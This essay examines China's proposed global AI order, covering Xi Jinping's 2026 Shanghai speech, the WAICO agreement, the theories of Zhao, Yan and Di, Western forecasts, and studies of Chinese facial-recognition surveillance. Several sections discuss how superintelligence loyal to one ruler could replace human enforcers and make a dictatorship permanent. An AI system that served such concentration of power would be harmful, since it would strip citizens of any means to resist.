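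Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of the proposed order at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English version (*Full text*, 2026), he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called for a global framework based on consensus "at an early date". He asked that AI not erode the diversity of civilisations. He also warned against "new historical injustice", meaning that poor countries might miss out on AI as they had on earlier technologies.

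His offers were more modest. China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. Shared among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, that is seven or eight places per country each year. China would also set up AI centres with six regional organisations and groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. These offers would help a weather service or a ministry, but they would not give any country a frontier laboratory.

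Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this is his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She is not sure he uses the phrase as AI safety researchers do, since Chinese officials also use "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Xi proposed laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, but no limit on how powerful an AI system any country may build.

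The conference's closing document is more guarded than the 2023 initiative about sharing technology. In 2023 the foreign ministry called for countries to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". In July 2026, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) called for countries to encourage open source "in a responsible manner", protect intellectual property and respect companies' own choices. These conditions are reasonable, and many Western governments would accept them, but they leave Beijing free to hold back its best models without contradicting its latest promises.

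### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation

China has also founded an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African states. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan also signed. More countries joined on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

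Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The table gives its main provisions as he describes them.

| Subject | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Seat | Shanghai |
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Tasks | Matching members that need AI with members that can supply it; training; aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards; joint research and open-source work |
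| Bodies | A Council of the member states, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Decisions | By consensus if possible, otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting; two-thirds of all members must attend |
| Funding | Annual dues from members; contributions from other governments, organisations, companies and individuals, if the Council approves; income from projects |
| Membership | Open to all states, subject to the Council's approval |
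| Start and exit | The agreement takes effect after three ratifications; a member can leave with at least a year's notice |

China has no veto under these rules. If all 38 founding members ratified the agreement, 26 would have to attend for a vote to count, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision, despite being fewer than half the members. Abstentions could lower the number further. Magliveras warns that in an organisation of only three members, a single vote could be enough. It would take two, because two-thirds of a two-member quorum rounds up to two, but he is right that WAICO could begin work with very few members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first country to ratify, and two more ratifications were still needed.

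Beijing's influence in WAICO will come mainly from outside the voting rules. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and makes most of the advanced AI that its members could share. The Council will base dues on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes and may also consider the size of each member's economy, so China will probably be among the largest contributors. Chinese AI companies could also donate if the Council agrees and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes.

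None of the tasks that Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, limit a training run or punish a member. He thinks WAICO could one day adopt binding principles, which could then shape what the UN does. But WAICO is the only international AI body that China has created, and the agreement covers only civilian AI. Even with binding principles, WAICO could not restrain China or any other member in the situation where restraint would matter most, a military project to build superintelligence.

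WAICO also departs from Beijing's position in 2023, when the foreign ministry supported talks on a governing institution within the UN framework. WAICO is independent of the UN, although its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and bring their work closer to the UN's. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an effort to shape global rules outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, so he evidently did not consider it hostile.

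### Non-interference when nobody can object

A government usually keeps its promises to other countries because they could retaliate, because it wants something from them, or because its own courts and voters would object. A decisive advantage would remove the fear of retaliation and most of the need for other countries' goodwill, and Chinese courts and voters can't overrule the Party. Whether China kept its promises would then depend on what its leaders believed and what suited them.

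Even sincere leaders would find it hard to keep a promise of non-interference, because ending the dangerous period means stopping reckless AI projects everywhere. If one were in California or Bangalore and the local government refused to close it, China would have to either interfere in another country's affairs and deny its "equal right" to develop AI, or let the danger continue. Chinese officials propose to settle such cases by consensus, but a single government could block it by refusing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's American plan has a similar problem, because it promises China non-interference while limiting which technologies China may have.

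It also matters who decides what counts as an internal affair. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so in its view neither sovereignty nor non-interference protects the island. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan gives the example of a language model that Taiwan is building from its own government data, traditional characters and minority languages, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. Xi praises cultural diversity, but she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

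In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name. Chinese officials said that Lithuania had interfered in China's affairs. Lithuanian exports to China collapsed, and the European Union accused Beijing of blocking them, which Beijing denied. If China had a decisive advantage, no trade court or rival power could make it accept anyone else's definition of interference.

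Beijing might well keep one part of the promise, which is not to tell friendly governments how to treat their own citizens. It has little to gain from interfering and has ideological reasons not to. A dominant China could therefore leave most rulers in place, sell them AI and ask only that they not oppose it on Taiwan, security or advanced AI. Many governments would find that tolerable, but their citizens might not, because a ruler with Chinese AI for surveillance and policing would be much harder to remove, and the official texts give citizens no way to appeal to anyone above their own government.

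### Equal access to advanced AI

China's record on access is mixed. Chinese companies have given away models that anyone can run, which the leading American companies have not done with their best systems. But Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models and has drafted export controls on AI. Tan adds that Beijing has put foreign companies on control and watch lists that limit their access to Chinese exports with both civilian and military uses. The lists include American rare earth companies and Japanese technology companies.

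These are the kind of unilateral measures that the 2023 initiative opposes. Beijing can answer that the United States imposed restrictions first and has gone much further, which is true of AI chips. But China's restrictions while it has a rival to fear do not show what it would do without one. A secure China might relax its restrictions, since sharing technology would no longer help a rival, or it might keep its best systems to itself because nobody could make it share them.

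China could also easily keep the promise in a narrow sense, by giving other countries access to a Chinese superintelligence over the internet. Those countries could use AI but not develop their own, and Beijing could end their access at any time. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. Countries that use open weights depend less on China than those that use an online service, because Beijing can't take the weights back. Published weights are therefore the firmest commitment China has made, though today's models would be worth little compared with a superintelligence.

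China could make promises of equal access harder to break by acting while other countries still have bargaining power. It could, for example, help them build large data centres under their own control or give them a share of the most advanced chips. Xi's training courses and weather warnings are useful, but a dominant China could stop providing them at any time.

### The authority of the United Nations

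Chinese officials have described the UN's role in several ways. An envoy in Vienna called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). The Shanghai chair's statement gives it a "central role", while Xi spoke of its "important role". These differences mean little, because the UN could not overrule China under any of them.

China is a permanent member of the Security Council, so it can already veto UN sanctions or military action against itself. In 2016 a tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled largely against China's claims in the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines, and China declared the ruling void. The United States similarly refused to comply with a 1986 International Court of Justice ruling over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

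The UN also depends on the United States and China for money. In *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames the two governments for the UN's financial troubles. A dominant China could easily afford to pay the UN's bills, but it could still ignore the UN's decisions.

China might still want to keep the UN. Most UN members are developing countries, many of which vote with Beijing, and a General Assembly resolution would make Chinese rules look internationally agreed. The UN would then give China's decisions legitimacy without being able to change them. It might at least get China to explain those decisions in public, which would be of some use to smaller countries with no other means of influence.

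Human control of AI is the commitment in these texts most likely to survive, because the Party needs it for its own safety. But the term "human control" does not specify which humans, so a system that obeyed only Xi would satisfy the wording of the 2023 initiative as well as one that answered to all of humanity.

### Beijing's answer to its critics

Critics say these proposals serve Chinese power. The Jamestown Foundation's *white paper promotes new world order*, for instance, describes the June white paper as a way for China to use the Global South's support to displace the United States.

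Chinese officials reply that the existing arrangements leave most countries out. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and that China's proposals are meant to create an open and non-discriminatory environment, according to China Daily (2026). Officials also point out that any country may join WAICO. According to a commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, the rules for AI are fragmented and lag behind the technology, and developing countries have far too little say in them.

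The strongest part of the reply is that China is offering developing countries a seat and a vote, while few of them have any influence over American AI companies or American export rules. The offer can help those countries and still serve Chinese interests, as American aid to Europe after 1945 helped Europe and served American interests. Tan notes that the spread of Chinese models would create markets for Chinese chips and cloud services, so Beijing also has commercial reasons to be generous.

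In the June white paper, Chinese officials also call China the major country with the best record on peace and security and cite its constitutional commitment to peaceful development, according to Xinhua's *White paper highlights China's contribution to promoting global governance* (2026). China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, while the United States has fought several. But throughout that time other countries, above all the United States, could resist China, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave if nobody could. The Party could also amend the constitution, as it did in 2018 when it removed the limit on Xi's terms as president.

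Deng Xiaoping told the UN General Assembly in 1974 that if China ever became a superpower that bullied and exploited others, the people of the world should oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. Nobody could follow that advice if China had a decisive advantage.

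## Chinese scholars' theories of world order

Chinese scholars have thought more than Chinese officials about who should lead the world and what gives a leader that right. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wants one political order for the whole world. Yan Xuetong, who studies international relations, asks how a rising power wins followers. Di Dongsheng, a political economist, has a plan for spreading Chinese AI. Zhao and Yan did not build their theories around AI, so applying them to a China with superintelligence is mostly inference.

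### A world with no outsiders

*Tianxia* (天下) means "all under heaven". Zhao, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, turned this ancient expression into a theory of world government. *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’ (Tian-xia,天下)* (Zhao, 2006) gives it three meanings: the earth, the hearts of all its people, and an institution that governs the world. A conqueror who took every country by force would have only the earth. Today's world has no such institution, so *A Political Philosophy of World* (Zhao, 2008) calls it a "non-world" whose states live in the lawless condition Thomas Hobbes described.

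Zhao thinks Western political theory goes wrong by treating the state as the largest political unit. He starts with the world and works down to states and families, so he sees nobody as a foreigner to defeat or a pagan to convert. According to a review of his book *All under Heaven*, states would keep their sovereignty, but a "world sovereignty" would cover questions that affect all of humanity. He doesn't think the United Nations can fill this role, because states use it to bargain and it can't stop a superpower.

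In Zhao's theory, any nation could govern tianxia if it knew best how to make all peoples happy, though he rules out a dictator or a superpower. A ruler's legitimacy would depend on whether people followed willingly. A ruler who lost their support would lose the "mandate of heaven", and the people could rightly revolt. Zhao prefers this test to elections, which he says money and the media distort. He also describes a Chinese tradition in which the elite decides for the people, on the grounds that most people don't know what is best for them.

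Zhao had a more definite procedure by November 2019, when philosophers discussed his work at the Free University of Berlin. *Berlin debates* (Zhao, Feger and colleagues) records his proposal for a "smart democracy", adapted from the ancient statesman Jizi. Jizi gave one vote each to the ruler, the ministers and the people, and two to divination. If both divinations went against a plan, it failed even when the ruler, ministers and people all wanted it. Zhao replaces divination with knowledge. The public would choose what it wanted, then a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars would approve or veto the choice. The committee members would be respected scholars, free of government and party control, but this leaves open who would appoint them.

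### Gains for everyone

Zhao's order also needs people to shift from "individual rationality", where each tries to get as much as possible for himself, to "relational rationality", where each first tries to reduce hostility on both sides and only then pursues his own gain. Zhao's examples come from Chinese villages, where neighbours used to help one another build houses and bring in the harvest without keeping accounts. Trust lowered their costs, so they all ended up with more than they could have got by bargaining. He adds that this custom has largely disappeared since capitalism took hold in the 1990s.

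Zhao turns the idea into a rule he calls "Confucian Improvement," under which one person's position may improve only if everyone else's improves too. This is stricter than what economists call a Pareto improvement, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. Suppose China, India and Brazil each have 10 units of wealth. A change that raises China to 14 and leaves the others at 10 is a Pareto improvement, but it fails Zhao's test. A change that raises China to 40 and the others to 11 passes both. The rule guarantees the weak a share of any gain, but it lets the strong gain far more.

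Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at the University of Kassel, objected in Berlin that even a slave society can have Pareto improvements, so we can't use a rule about improvements to judge whether a society is just. Zhao conceded that his rule would not produce perfect justice or full equality but still thought it better than the alternatives.

Luise Müller of the Technical University of Dresden asked what would make everyone follow the rule. She used Rousseau's example of hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Each hunter needs to know that the others won't leave to chase a hare, and she asked whether tianxia would need a central power to punish those who did. Zhao answered that altruism is too rare to rely on and that political authority can become dictatorship. He said he lacked the wisdom to offer a practical strategy.

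This is a serious gap when the theory is applied to AI. In the RAND model of the AI race, two governments with relational rationality would both choose caution. But each would still need to know that the other was being cautious, which is the assurance Müller asked for.

### What the Zhou dynasty achieved

Zhao's historical model is the Zhou dynasty, which he dates to about 1046–256 BC in the Berggruen Institute's *Can this ancient Chinese philosophy save us from global chaos*. The Zhou had overthrown a stronger kingdom, the Shang, and had to hold together many peoples they could not rule directly. They created a network of sub-states with their own economies, armies and cultures. By Zhao's account, the centre decided which rulers were legitimate but otherwise interfered only when one member attacked another. The Asian Review of Books' *“Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance” by Zhao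 Tingyang* explains that the system worked because joining brought more benefits than staying out. In 221 BC the first emperor replaced the sub-states with provinces under central control. Later dynasties treated foreign countries as sub-states in theory, and Zhao says those countries could choose whether to send tribute.

Ge Zhaoguang, a historian at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks admirers of tianxia have idealised its past. He contributed a chapter on tianxia as a "new utopia" to *Utopia and Utopianism in the Contemporary Chinese Context*, edited by Wang, Leung and Zhang (2020). He argues that the old idea ranked a civilised centre above the barbarians around it, so it always had outsiders. Joyce Liu, in *The Paradox of Tianxia Co-existence*, draws on Ge and others to argue that tianxia's expansion was colonial.

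Another chapter of the book, by the historian Cho-yun Hsu, is less flattering to the Zhou. He describes their kingdom as a network of royal relatives stationed across conquered land, and calls the mandate of heaven political propaganda. After the Zhou lost their capital around 770 BC, some two dozen vassal states began to fight for supremacy, and about five hundred years of turmoil followed.

In Berlin, Sun Xiangchen, also of Fudan, said that tianxia was an ideal nobody had ever achieved, and that later emperors used its name to justify despotism. Zhao accepted that the Zhou kings really ruled for only 275 years, about a third of the dynasty. But he argued that the system lasted some 800 years, because even the warlords wanted to lead tianxia rather than replace it. He added that he took the concept from the Zhou but invented the theory himself, and that the true history of the Zhou matters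 little to it because a philosopher's job is to develop great ideas.

If Zhao invented the theory, Ge's history can't refute it, but Zhao also can't cite the Zhou, his best evidence, to show that it works. He does not always separate the invented theory from the history. In his 2006 paper he says that the empire of All-under-Heaven has "never really existed", but later contrasts its success in keeping the peace with the failures of the United Nations.

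### Whether tianxia is a new hegemony

In *Chinese visions of world order*, William Callahan (2008) argues that tianxia is a new hegemony that updates the hierarchy of imperial China for the present century, although its supporters present it as an order in which no state dominates. An order that includes everyone also needs a way to deal with people who don't want to belong to it. Zhao proposes to "transform" enemies into friends, which lets the centre decide what they should become.

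Parts of Zhao's own paper support Callahan. Zhao writes that interfering with a person's liberty might be an unacceptable mistake, but that damaging harmony is "the first political mistake". A dissident who disturbed the peace would therefore start at a disadvantage. E-International Relations' *Re-Worlding China* similarly argues that if harmony is supposed to arise naturally from belonging to tianxia, tianxia's members are in effect obliged to be harmonious.

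Zhao replies that it is wrong to impose values on others, so the centre may only set an example and wait for people to follow. He also says tianxia does not belong to the Chinese, since Mongols and Manchus used the idea when they ruled China and the Chinese accepted their dynasties as legitimate.

The second reply shows that tianxia need not favour one nation, but it doesn't support the claim that people join willingly, because both the Mongols and the Manchus conquered China. In a footnote, Zhao cites a letter that the Manchu king sent to the Ming emperor before declaring war. The king wrote that heaven would punish the emperor's abuses and give all under heaven to someone of greater virtue. Zhao finds the letter interesting as an appeal to justice, but it also shows how easily a strong power can use tianxia to justify an attack.

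### Leadership that others trust

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University in Beijing focuses on how powerful states behave now. He asks why a rising state can overtake a dominant one that is richer, better armed and more inventive, and he attributes this to political leadership. In his theory, which he calls moral realism, a state's strength determines its interests, and its type of leadership determines how it pursues them.

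Yan Xuetong distinguishes three main types of international leadership. A humane authority keeps its promises and applies the same rules to everyone, including itself. A hegemon is reliable towards its allies but treats its rivals by harsher rules. A tyranny relies on force, and nobody trusts it. For Yan, the decisive quality is strategic credibility, meaning that other states believe the leader will do what it has promised. In his 2019 book *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, reviewed in the New York Journal of Books, he argues that a rising power gains credibility through moral conduct, and that credibility brings it authority and more power.

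In this theory, morality is useful as well as good. The blogger alicemaz summarises the reasoning in *china's rise and xunist realism*: no state can realistically rule the world by force, and smaller states will move to a rival if the state leading them becomes tyrannical or capricious. In *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*, Yan (2016) advises China to form more military partnerships abroad and build a more humane society at home.

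By these standards, China would be a hegemon at best if it promised every country equal access to AI and then cut off those that supported Taiwan. Yan does not use this example, but it shows that his theory can be used to condemn Chinese conduct as well as American.

*Hegemony in Chinese* argues that humane authority still reproduces the hierarchy that Chinese writers criticise in American hegemony. The paper also explains that the Chinese word *ba* (霸), usually translated as "hegemony", implies immoral leadership, not just leadership. When officials promise that China will never seek hegemony, they may be promising to lead well rather than not to lead. Yan could reply that a hierarchy is much better when its leader obeys its own rules. That is true, but his theory gives the other states no formal way to enforce those rules.

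### Encircling the cities from the countryside

In *China's AI Strategy* (September 2025), Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, compares American AI companies to Daoists in search of immortality, because they hope that a general model will suddenly become godlike. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals. He doubts that the American breakthrough will ever come, because AI may keep getting closer to that point without reaching it. He also expects the American AI bubble to burst between 2026 and 2030.

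Mao Zedong won the Chinese civil war by gaining strength in the countryside before he took the cities, and Di applies this strategy to AI. China and the United States have fewer than two billion people between them, and more than six billion live elsewhere. Di thinks the country that collects those people's data and earns money from them will improve its AI faster, so the "intermediate" countries where they live will decide the contest.

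He wants China to win them over with subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure, and to sell at a loss if necessary. The products he lists include self-driving cars, household robots, teaching and surgical systems, and "even military operational systems". He also wants Chinese developers to keep giving models away. He praises this openness for frustrating American companies' hopes of a monopoly, but selling below cost to capture a market is also a common way to build a monopoly.

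Di partly acknowledges the plan's weak points. He admits that the United States leads in computing power and that higher pay draws China's best researchers there. He expects a Chinese counterattack in chips within about five years. His explanation for China's strength in algorithms is a much more serious weakness. He claims that Chinese people have an innate ethnic talent for mathematics, but his evidence is photographs of Olympiad winners and AI research teams, which can't separate talent from schooling or from the number of people who choose the subject.

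Di is also gloomier than the officials who promise shared benefits. He expects AI to destroy jobs without replacing them. He also expects it to divide humanity into people who control AI and live long, healthy lives, and people whom AI controls, who will be poor and live inside an illusion designed for them. He predicts that governments will give most to whoever frightens them most, which he calls "distribution according to disruption". He applies this to all societies, including China's. He does not ask which group the customers in his intermediate countries would belong to.

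### A China that nobody could refuse

None of the three scholars wrote these works about a China with a decisive advantage, so the answers in this table are inferences from their ideas.

| If China alone held decisive advantage | Zhao's tianxia | Yan's moral realism | Di's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would decide? | The expert committees on paper, and in practice whoever appointed them | China's leaders | Chinese suppliers and the government behind them |
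| Could others leave? | No, because the order has no outside | Only with China's permission, because no rival could protect them | They could keep open models they had already downloaded, but would struggle to replace Chinese military systems |
| What would restrain China? | Its leaders' desire for willing support | Its leaders' desire for a good reputation | Very little, once its competitors had gone |

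In both Zhao's and Yan's theories, others' ability to reject the centre restrains it. In Zhao's theory the people can withdraw their support and revolt, and in Yan's the smaller states can choose another leader. A superintelligence that ran the police and the army could make revolt hopeless, and if one state had a decisive advantage, the smaller states would have no other leader to choose. Yan's categories would still distinguish a kind ruler from a cruel one, but they would no longer explain why a ruler should be kind.

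Tianxia has one advantage over Beijing's promise of non-interference, which would protect even a reckless AI project abroad. Zhao's world sovereignty covers dangers to all of humanity, and in Berlin he named technology among the problems that need a world system, so the centre would have grounds to close the project. But the closure would fail the test of Confucian Improvement if it left the project's owner worse off. He would have to receive enough compensation, unless the project would probably have killed him along with everyone else.

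His committees could also matter if they existed before anyone gained a decisive advantage and had some power of their own, such as control over part of the world's AI chips. Their vetoes would be only advisory once one government could ignore them.

### Disagreements and influence

These scholars don't form a single Chinese school. Yan opposes the idea of a "Chinese school" of international relations, according to MEMRI, and works within the Western tradition of realism. Yan recommends military partnerships, while Zhao regards deterrence, sanctions and the balance of power as moves in a game that has never resolved a deep conflict. Di expects more conflict than harmony in the age of AI.

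In *The New Tianxia*, the historian Xu Jilin (2018) proposes a version of tianxia without a centre or a hierarchy, and directs it against Chinese ultra-nationalists. Ge opposes both Chinese and European claims to be the centre of history. He also takes foreigners' fears seriously. Ge (2015) recalls that when he visited Seoul in 2012, a Korean journalist and two professors asked him whether a stronger China wanted to bring back the tribute system.

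Little public evidence shows what China's leaders take from these theories. Di often talks to officials at the economic planning, industry and foreign ministries, but that doesn't prove they follow his advice. His essay fits the government's policy of spreading AI through the economy, but it can't have inspired the AI Plus plan, which came out a month earlier. The export controls that Beijing drafted in October 2026 partly contradict his advice to spread Chinese AI as widely as possible.

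State media reviewed one of Yan's books favourably. Yet ten years after he called for more military partnerships, China's only treaty ally is still North Korea.

Zhao's theory conflicts with official doctrine even more directly. Beijing calls the equality of sovereign states its foremost premise, while Zhao would put a world institution above states. The Party would be unlikely to accept vetoes from scholars it did not control. Zhao's vocabulary has had more success than his proposals. Li Xin, in a 2021 review of essays on tianxia, writes that mainland writers often appeal to the ancient idea to justify China's rise, and Tang (2025), in *All Under Heaven?*, discusses Xi's Global Governance Initiative alongside it. Officials can easily use the language of harmony without adopting the committees that could overrule them.

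## Western forecasts and judgements of a China-led order

Most Western analysts expect China to seek deference from other countries rather than govern them. The best-known forecasts were made before ChatGPT and describe a China that other powers can still resist. Writers on advanced AI don't assume that resistance will remain possible, and they fear a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Their critics reply that an American superintelligence might lead to a similar outcome.

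### A sphere of influence or a new world leader

In *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020), Nadège Rolland expects China to want a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony". It would be partial because China would dominate a sphere of influence, mostly in the Global South, and leave the rest of the world alone. It would be loose because Beijing would not run other countries directly. It would be malleable because any country could belong, near or far, democratic or not, as long as it respected China's authority and interests.

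Rolland drew on Party statements, Chinese scholars' writings and private conversations with Chinese experts. She found many complaints about the existing order and very little about how a new one would work. She concludes that the leaders mainly want a world in which liberal ideas no longer threaten the Party. Her method is limited because she had no access to the leaders' own thinking and many of the scholars repeat the official line. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, she said that outlining a Chinese order required "some degree of informed speculation".

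In *The long game*, Rush Doshi (2021) draws on a large collection of Party documents and officials' memoirs to argue that China has been trying since 1989 to displace the United States. In his theory, a leading state controls others by forcing them, rewarding them or convincing them that it has a right to lead. A rising state has to weaken the leader's control over it, build control over its own neighbours, and then do both worldwide.

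By Doshi's account, China began weakening American influence once the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse had made the United States look more dangerous. It started building its own order in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis made America look weaker, and extended this effort worldwide after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016. If China succeeded by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, American troops might have left Japan and South Korea, Taiwan would belong to China, and the PLA would have bases around the world. Doshi expects such an order to be more coercive than the present one and to reward well-connected elites at the expense of voters.

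Many specialists doubt that China has a plan of this kind. Wang Jisi of Peking University has said that no strategy could cover all of China's national interests. A review in Lawfare accepts that Beijing has spent decades reducing its exposure to American power, but finds that Doshi's sources do not show that it wants to be the only superpower.

Doshi and Rolland are closer than this dispute suggests. Like Rolland, Doshi uses the phrase "partial hegemony" for China's future position in the developing world, though he thinks it could spread to the industrialised countries. Neither was writing about a China with superintelligence, and Doshi mentions AI only as one of several industries that Beijing wants to lead. A brief from Rolland's institute, the National Bureau of Asian Research, gives the best clue to what either forecast implies for such a China. It suggests that partial hegemony could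 become full hegemony if China had the means and no power emerged to balance it, and that Beijing would then be more likely to use force. A decisive advantage would meet both conditions. In Doshi's terms, China could force other countries to comply and would have less need to reward or convince them.

A newer forecast reaches a similar conclusion, although it covers only the near to medium term. In *China* (Fravel, 2025), a Chatham House chapter, Taylor Fravel writes that China's leaders want a world of sovereign states in which a country's influence matches its capabilities. That rule gives great powers special privileges. If one country were more capable than all others combined, the same rule would justify letting it decide almost everything.

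### How AI could replace a ruler's enforcers

No ruler can repress a country alone. Punishing a dissident takes people to notice him, people to decide that he matters and people to arrest him. The ruler has to pay them all, and any of them may take a bribe, warn the target or refuse. Nor can he know in advance how many of his officers will refuse. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the Party found other commanders, so his refusal didn't save the protesters. That December, the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days.

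Anthropic points out that powerful AI may remove this dependence. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines that AI systems loyal to the dictator would then assess every citizen for signs of dissent, helped by near-perfect lie detection. Millions of robots would police the streets, and a robot army would obey one leader. Coups and revolts would become impossible, so a dictatorship could last indefinitely.

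A dictator would need different technologies to shrink his security service than to make repression permanent. Cameras with facial recognition already do part of the watching, and language models could do much of the judging by reading everyone's messages. A small security service could then do the work of a large one, but it would still need people willing to make arrests and, in a crisis, to shoot. Only robots that can use force would replace everyone able to refuse. Even then, the dictator would have to trust whoever built and maintained the machines, and rivals could fight over control of them when he died.

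None of this depends on Chinese culture or communism. An American president with the same machines would need soldiers and police just as little.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition, is the best test of whether AI helps the Party keep control. The researchers used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. They found that local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of typical spread around the average) when unrest was one standard deviation higher.

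It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police don't control. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, rain or thunder affects whether people in a particular city join in. The researchers tested if weather that favoured protests led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

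A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Police AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other government departments had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities buying more technology.

The result for AI without cameras is fragile, because it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only two of the study's four versions of the test. Even a place with two standard deviations more police AI than average would still have about half as much weather-driven unrest as an average place, by the study's estimates. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

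There is some direct evidence that AI replaces enforcers. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. But the Party still relies on an enormous number of people. Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State* treats Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive. An article in China Leadership Monitor says that local officials and informants still do most of the monitoring of "Key Individuals", a police category that includes repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities.

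Both accounts can be true, because a police force can hire fewer recruits while still relying on its informants as before. Together they suggest that AI has made Chinese repression more effective and somewhat cheaper, but is far from removing the need for people. Anthropic's strongest example, the mass use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, fits this. The technology let the police watch far more people than they could have without it, but people still ran the camps. Nobody can test the claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent until AI capable of this exists.

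The study also found that spending on repression funds further AI development. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest were making about 49 per cent more software products two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely to start exporting.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance systems

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same researchers (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiled records of 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215.

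Autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, after accounting for buyers' wealth, their distance from China and the pattern of China's other high-technology exports. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years when they had more unrest, and their elections tended to become less free and fair at the same time. Mature democracies showed neither pattern.

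This is good evidence of who buys Chinese systems and when, but weaker evidence of what the systems do. A government that is cracking down may buy cameras and harass the opposition as part of one plan, in which case its elections would have deteriorated even without the cameras. The researchers knew the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals and couldn't see how the buyers used what they bought. Anthropic therefore goes beyond this evidence when it says Chinese exports have helped foreign autocrats to stifle dissent.

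Autocrats also have other suppliers. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data made 8.5 purchases, of which 2.2 came from China and 0.8 from the United States, so nearly two-thirds came from elsewhere. The average mature democracy made more than twice as many purchases in total.

Doshi writes that order abroad often reflects order at home, and the tilt in China's exports supports this claim. China developed these systems partly to control its own citizens, and governments with similar aims wanted them. A China with a decisive advantage could supply friendly rulers with much better systems, but a ruler whose police depended on Chinese AI would find it hard to disobey China.

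### A comfortable future that stops improving

One argument for preferring an American lead is much more favourable to China than Anthropic's or Aschenbrenner's. It rests on the roughly utilitarian premise that everyone's wellbeing matters, including that of people born centuries from now and perhaps of conscious computer programs. On this view, freedom and democracy matter only if they make lives better, and a Chinese-led future could be fairly good for most of those living in it.

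The treatment of minorities, terrible as it is, would count for little in the total because nearly everyone in that future would be culturally Han Chinese. This is the least attractive step in the argument. Minorities would be few partly because the state had forced them to assimilate or excluded them from new settlements, so carrying out the harm would itself reduce its weight in the calculation. Anyone who thinks that people have rights, or that cultures have value in themselves, will reject this step regardless of the numbers.

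Repression might also ease for the majority. Rulers who fear an uprising punish harmless criticism because it could spread. If everyone knew that a superintelligence had made an uprising impossible, leaders could let people complain and march, and use small drones to stop anyone who became violent. Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, which gives some support to the idea that fear drives repression.

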